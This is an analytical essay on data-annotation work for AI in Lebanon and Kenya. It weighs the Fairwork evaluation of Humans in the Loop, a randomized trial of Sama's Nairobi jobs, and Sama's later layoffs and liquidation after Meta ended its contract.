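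Jones's claim that refugees label the streets they fled is harder to support. In *Refugee work in the digital economy*, a report on a 2019 workshop in Edinburgh, Andreas Hackl says that refugees labeled satellite images of other countries and footage of American streets for driverless cars. Some could also have labeled images of Syria, but his description suggests that the places were often unfamiliar.

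There is better evidence that data work can contribute to systems used on refugees. Germany's migration office analyzes asylum seekers' speech to help judge where they come from. Miceli reports that the office confirmed, in answer to questions from members of parliament, that workers hired through the platform Clickworker had helped produce voice samples for the system. The workers were not necessarily refugees, and the system is not military, but the case gives Jones's broader worry about surveillance some factual basis.

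In 2021 Miceli held a three-day workshop with 15 data workers in Syria. The workers wanted a mandatory clause requiring clients to disclose how they intended to use the data. This would only partly address Jones's objection to secrecy. An annotator who cannot afford to turn down any project gains little from learning that one is for surveillance, unless she can refuse it without losing later work.

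### The vendor's response

Humans in the Loop does not seem to have replied publicly to Al Hammada, but it agreed to an evaluation by Fairwork, an Oxford-based research project that rates companies on working conditions. Between June 2024 and May 2025, Alyanak and colleagues examined company documents, surveyed 19 workers and interviewed six. They gave the vendor six points out of ten after it made 14 changes to its policies. The score is weak evidence about conditions in Lebanon, because the researchers' meetings with Anera, the vendor's Lebanese partner, stalled. They suspected that the violence there was the reason.

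The evaluation shows that setting a minimum wage was not enough to protect workers' pay. The vendor's first audit found that workers in some places lost up to 40 percent of their expected earnings to deductions such as bank fees, currency conversion and taxes, which would reduce €4 an hour to €2.40. The vendor now limits its partners' deductions for bank charges and similar fees to 10 percent. It raised its minimum to €5 in March 2025, according to Alyanak and colleagues, though its own annual report gives €4.80.

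Humans in the Loop also excludes projects for military and defense companies, which addresses part of Jones's criticism. But Alyanak and colleagues list facial recognition and "smart city surveillance" among the applications its work has supported, so the ban does not cover the other uses that worry him.

The changes do less about Al Hammada's main complaints. The company now asks annotators how often they have to redo work, but it has not promised to pay them for it or guaranteed them a certain number of projects. It aims to move at least 1 percent of its freelancers into staff jobs by 2028, which would be about two people at its current size. Fairwork gave it no points for representation because it had not clearly committed to recognize and bargain with an independent union. Humans in the Loop says that annotators democratically elected the members of its advisory board in 2024, but its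 evaluators, Alyanak and colleagues, found that staff selected them from applications and that elections would begin in 2026.

The company's workforce has also shrunk, from 486 active annotators in 2021, according to Humans in the Loop's *Impact Report 2021*, to 168 in 2025, almost the same number as in 2019. Ten of them were in Lebanon, where they worked on 14 projects. *Refugees in the Digital Economy*, the introduction to a collection of research on the subject, concludes that online work does not currently provide decent jobs for refugees on a large scale, and these numbers are consistent with this.

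Humans in the Loop plans to expand two training programs in Uganda and Rwanda in 2026. The programs reached 50 people in 2025, some of them in refugee camps. The company reports that all 50 went "into paid work", but the only paid work it describes for them is a practice project, for which the Ugandan trainees earned $200 each. It also says it wants more annotators and more consistent earnings for them. Unless clients order much more work, those goals will conflict, because each new annotator will leave fewer projects for teams like Al Hammada's.

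## What a randomized trial and Sama's later history show

Sama offered its staff in Nairobi a regular monthly wage, which is what Al Hammada's team in Lebanon wants. It also let economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology test, in a randomized trial, whether its jobs made people better off. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reported the results in May 2021, four months before Rest of World published Jones's excerpt. The trial is the strongest evidence that impact sourcing can raise incomes.

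### How the trial worked

Sama ran a free course called AI 101, which took five hours a day for ten days and covered basic digital skills, data work and job hunting. Graduates could apply to work at Sama's delivery center, where staff tagged images and classified data for clients such as Google and Walmart. The researchers wanted to separate the effect of the course from the effect of the job.

The researchers enrolled 1,115 low-income applicants and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group of 281 got neither the course nor a referral. Another 286 got a place on the course but no chance of a job at Sama afterwards. The remaining 548 got the course and a referral to Sama, but still had to pass its interviews. This group was larger because Sama needed staff for a big client contract and, for three months, insisted that everyone who got the course also get a referral. Interviewers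 phoned participants about 16 months after they joined and again at about two and a half years.

Random sorting matters because Sama chose whom to hire. Someone who passes several rounds of vetting would probably have done fairly well elsewhere, so comparing Sama's employees with other young people would overstate Sama's effect. A lottery makes the groups similar on average at the start. The researchers then compared the whole groups, including people who skipped the course or never got a job. Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Sama, so the comparison probably understates the job's effect on those who got it.

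### What a referral was worth

The table shows the results from the final survey. For the two groups that took the course, each figure is the control group's average plus the difference the researchers estimated.

| Final survey | Control | Course only | Course and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, Kenyan shillings | 13,400 | 15,500 | 18,400 |
| Men's monthly earnings | 17,200 | 21,000 | 21,600 |
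| Women's monthly earnings | 10,200 | 10,100 | 16,400 |
| Hours worked per week | 27 | 28 | 33 |
| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |

People with a referral earned 37 percent more than the control group, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Much of the gain came from working about 22 percent more hours, so their hourly earnings were only about 12 percent higher. This fits Janah's view that the main problem for people like Ken Kihara was finding an employer at all.

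Women with a referral earned 60 percent more than women in the control group, while the gain for men was 26 percent. In shillings the gains are closer, at about 6,100 a month for women and 4,400 for men, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that women benefited more. The men's gain is also uncertain, because chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in ten. Even with a referral, women earned slightly less than men in the control group.

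The pandemic made a Sama job more valuable, because the control group's income fell while Sama's staff could work from home. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced its first restrictions in March 2020. Among people interviewed before then, the referral group earned about 27 percent more than the control group. That is still a large gain, and it is probably more typical of ordinary times.

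The trial may also explain Janah's much larger claim that Samasource raised incomes by nearly 400 percent. The referral group's earnings rose by about 400 percent between the first survey and the last. But the control group's rose by about 265 percent, from 3,700 shillings a month to 13,400, although almost none of its members had worked at Sama. Most applicants were young and out of work, and many would have found a job in the next two and a half years anyway. A company that surveyed only its own workers would have credited itself with those gains too.

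The course did little without the job. After 16 months, people who had only taken the course were doing somewhat worse than the control group. By the end they earned 15 percent more than the control group, but chance could explain the difference. The improvement came from the men. Women who had only taken the course still earned about 1 percent less than women in the control group and were 5 percentage points more likely to be unemployed, though chance could explain these gaps too.

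Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course raised people's hopes of a technology job without giving them a way to get one, so some held out instead of taking other work. Another possibility is that the study itself kept them waiting. Trainees in this group were told at the start that they could apply to Sama after about a year, but the study ran on and they remained ineligible. The researchers doubt that this caused the early drop in earnings, because trainees interviewed later, who should have given up waiting by then, were doing no better. However, their estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

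### About $1.50 an hour

Entry-level staff at the delivery center received an average of $301 a month in salary and benefits, including health care, a pension and subsidized meals. They typically worked 22 nine-hour shifts a month, which comes to about $1.50 an hour. Atkin and colleagues call this compensation generous because it was about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

The hourly figure is close to what the slowest annotators in Lebanon earned from piece rates. Sama's job was better because the work came every month. A year of it paid about $3,600, more than twice what the average annotator at Humans in the Loop received in 2025.

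Jones's statement that microwork pays just enough to keep a person alive does not fit these workers. Members of the referral group were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to have a bank account and 11 points more likely to have savings. They also rated their lives half a point higher on a ten-point scale and depended less on money from relatives and the government.

### Whom the trial leaves out

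Applicants needed a high school certificate and good English. They were poor by Nairobi's standards, but better placed than many people in a refugee camp. The trial did not study refugees or freelancers on piece rates, so its results provide little evidence about Dadaab, Shatila or Al Hammada's team. They do show that impact sourcing can help the people it employs.

Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, carried out the study with Sama as a partner, and Sama's hiring needs changed the size of the groups. That is a reason for caution, although the lottery made it hard for the company to produce a good result just by picking strong candidates.

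The first follow-up's results are less reliable than the final survey's. Interviewers first reached about 91 percent of the control group but only about 61 percent of the referral group, partly because people with jobs were busy when they called. They later phoned outside working hours, and at the final survey they reached about 85 percent of both groups.

Average life satisfaction could also hide serious harm to a small number of people. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, describes Sama staff who reported lasting psychological trauma after labeling graphic sexual and violent text for OpenAI. Its entry dates the case to November 2021, after the trial's surveys had ended.

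The trial also can't settle Jones's complaint about fairness, because it only compares workers with similar people who got no referral. The researchers did not study what Sama's clients paid or what the data was worth to them, and both are needed to judge how fairly Sama and its clients shared the value of the work.

### Leaving Sama for something better

In 2017 Sama told a meeting in New York that it wanted workers to move on within two years, according to Vota (2026) in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, published on ICTworks, a site about technology in international development. Vota describes the idea as a ladder, with workers gaining skills at Sama, then leaving for better jobs and making room for others. The article is critical, but Vota was once a supporter who argued in 2011 that small digital tasks could help young people climb out of poverty.

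The average entry-level worker stayed for 25 months, close to Sama's target. Where they went next is less clear. By the trial's final survey, about one in eight members of the referral group had worked at Sama and left. On average they earned nearly as much as those who were still there, which Vota reasonably calls the best evidence that the ladder worked for some. Some had evidently moved up, but the trial's tables also imply that about 28 percent were unemployed, almost the same share as in the control group. People may also leave a job because they have found a better one, so these groups were not random.

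Sama's own surveys of former workers are weaker evidence. Vota reports that ImpactMatters, which audits charities' claims, found in 2016 that only 32 percent of the former workers in Sama's sample had completed the follow-up survey. A case study by Solutions for Youth Employment cited the same kind of survey for a claim that 85 percent of former workers went on working or studying. If a similar share replied, that 85 percent represents only about 27 percent of the people Sama tried to reach. People who had found good jobs may well have been more willing to answer.

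### Nine years with Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, hired Sama in 2017 to label data, and about 1,500 people worked on the contract. Sama later also took on content moderation for Facebook, which meant reviewing posts and deciding whether to remove them. In 2019 a moderator, Daniel Motaung, led an attempt to form a union, and Sama fired him. Vota cites TIME's report that Sama, in the dismissal letter, accused Motaung of putting its relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

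Motaung's case is some of the evidence Jones lacked about organizing in vendors' offices. Motaung had a salary and colleagues in the same building, and still lost his job after trying to organize them. Even if Sama's account of his behavior is right, the letter suggests that Sama dismissed him partly to please the client.

Workers could also lose income when a client's project ended. After Sama dropped its OpenAI project in early 2022, most of the roughly three dozen people on it moved to lower-paid work and the others lost their jobs. In January 2023 Sama gave up content moderation and cut about 200 jobs. According to Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), a 2024 lawsuit alleged that 140 former moderators had severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety.

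Sama still labeled data for Meta, including material from its smart glasses. In February 2026, workers said that they had seen bank cards, nudity, sex and people using the bathroom, according to the AI Incident Database. Some of the people in the footage apparently did not know they were being recorded. Lawsuits and regulators' inquiries followed. Jones worried about workers who did not know what their labels were for. This case raises a different concern, because the workers could clearly see what they were labeling and the people in the footage had not agreed to be watched.

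Meta paused the work in March and then ended the contract. On April 16, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta program, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Shopifreaks reports a notice period of six days.

The companies gave different reasons. Sama said it had tried to keep the work but Meta had decided to leave. Annepeace Alwala, who ran Sama's Kenyan operation, told Capital FM that "client programs evolve" and that this was standard in the industry. Meta said Sama had not met its standards, according to the website AI Directory. HapaKenya (2026), a Kenyan news site, suggested the timing reflected the mounting legal and regulatory pressure on both companies. The timing makes a connection with the smart-glasses reports likely, but it does not show whether Meta objected to how Sama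 handled the footage or to the publicity.

### The liquidation

Perrigo (2026) reported in TIME on November 9, 2026, that Sama was winding down and selling off its assets. The article, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, drew on a letter to Sama's creditors.

Sama blamed a client's decision for the layoffs in April and lawsuits for its closure in November. Both explanations could be true, since lawsuits are expensive and Sama had just lost a contract that supported a large part of its Nairobi business. But most of the 1,108 workers had received their notices almost seven months earlier, when Meta left, so the workers who sued can't simply be blamed for their colleagues' job losses. If the moderators' claims are right, the lawsuits also reflect harm from the work that Sama and Meta had left the moderators to bear.

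Vota sees a larger failure by the institutions that promoted impact sourcing. The Rockefeller Foundation pledged nearly $100 million to a digital jobs program in Africa in 2013, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's private investment arm, also treated impact sourcing as a way to develop poor economies. Vota argues that neither considered what would happen if a major client left. The criticism also applies to the evidence. The trial took place while Sama was hiring, and people left one at a time. Nobody measured what happens when more than a thousand people with the same experience start looking for work in one city at once.

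The trial gives some reasons for concern. Only about 11 percent of the control group worked in outsourcing, online freelancing or information technology at the final survey, and people who had only taken Sama's course were not clearly more likely to do so. Two years of work experience is more valuable to an employer than a ten-day course, but there may not be many employers in Nairobi who want it. Most people had also saved little from the job. Among participants who reported their savings, the referral group had about 7,700 shillings more than the control group, less than half a month of the referral group's average earnings.

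People still benefited from the wages they earned before April 2026. Two or three years of better pay can cover school fees or clear a debt, and the trial is good evidence that Sama's jobs provided better pay. The promise of a lasting way out of poverty was more ambitious, because it required that the job continue or that workers could move to one as good. For most of Sama's staff in Nairobi, whether the job continued depended on Meta, which did not employ them. A contract requiring Meta to give several months' notice or pay into a severance fund would have shifted some of that risk from the workers to Meta.

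Former workers are now trying to make Meta bear some of the cost. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that focuses on technology companies in Africa, has called for compensation for Sama's workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the moderators' legal fight will test whether Meta can avoid responsibility for people it never formally employed. Sama has begun to liquidate, so if the courts hold only Sama responsible, the moderators will have to seek compensation from a company that already has other creditors.
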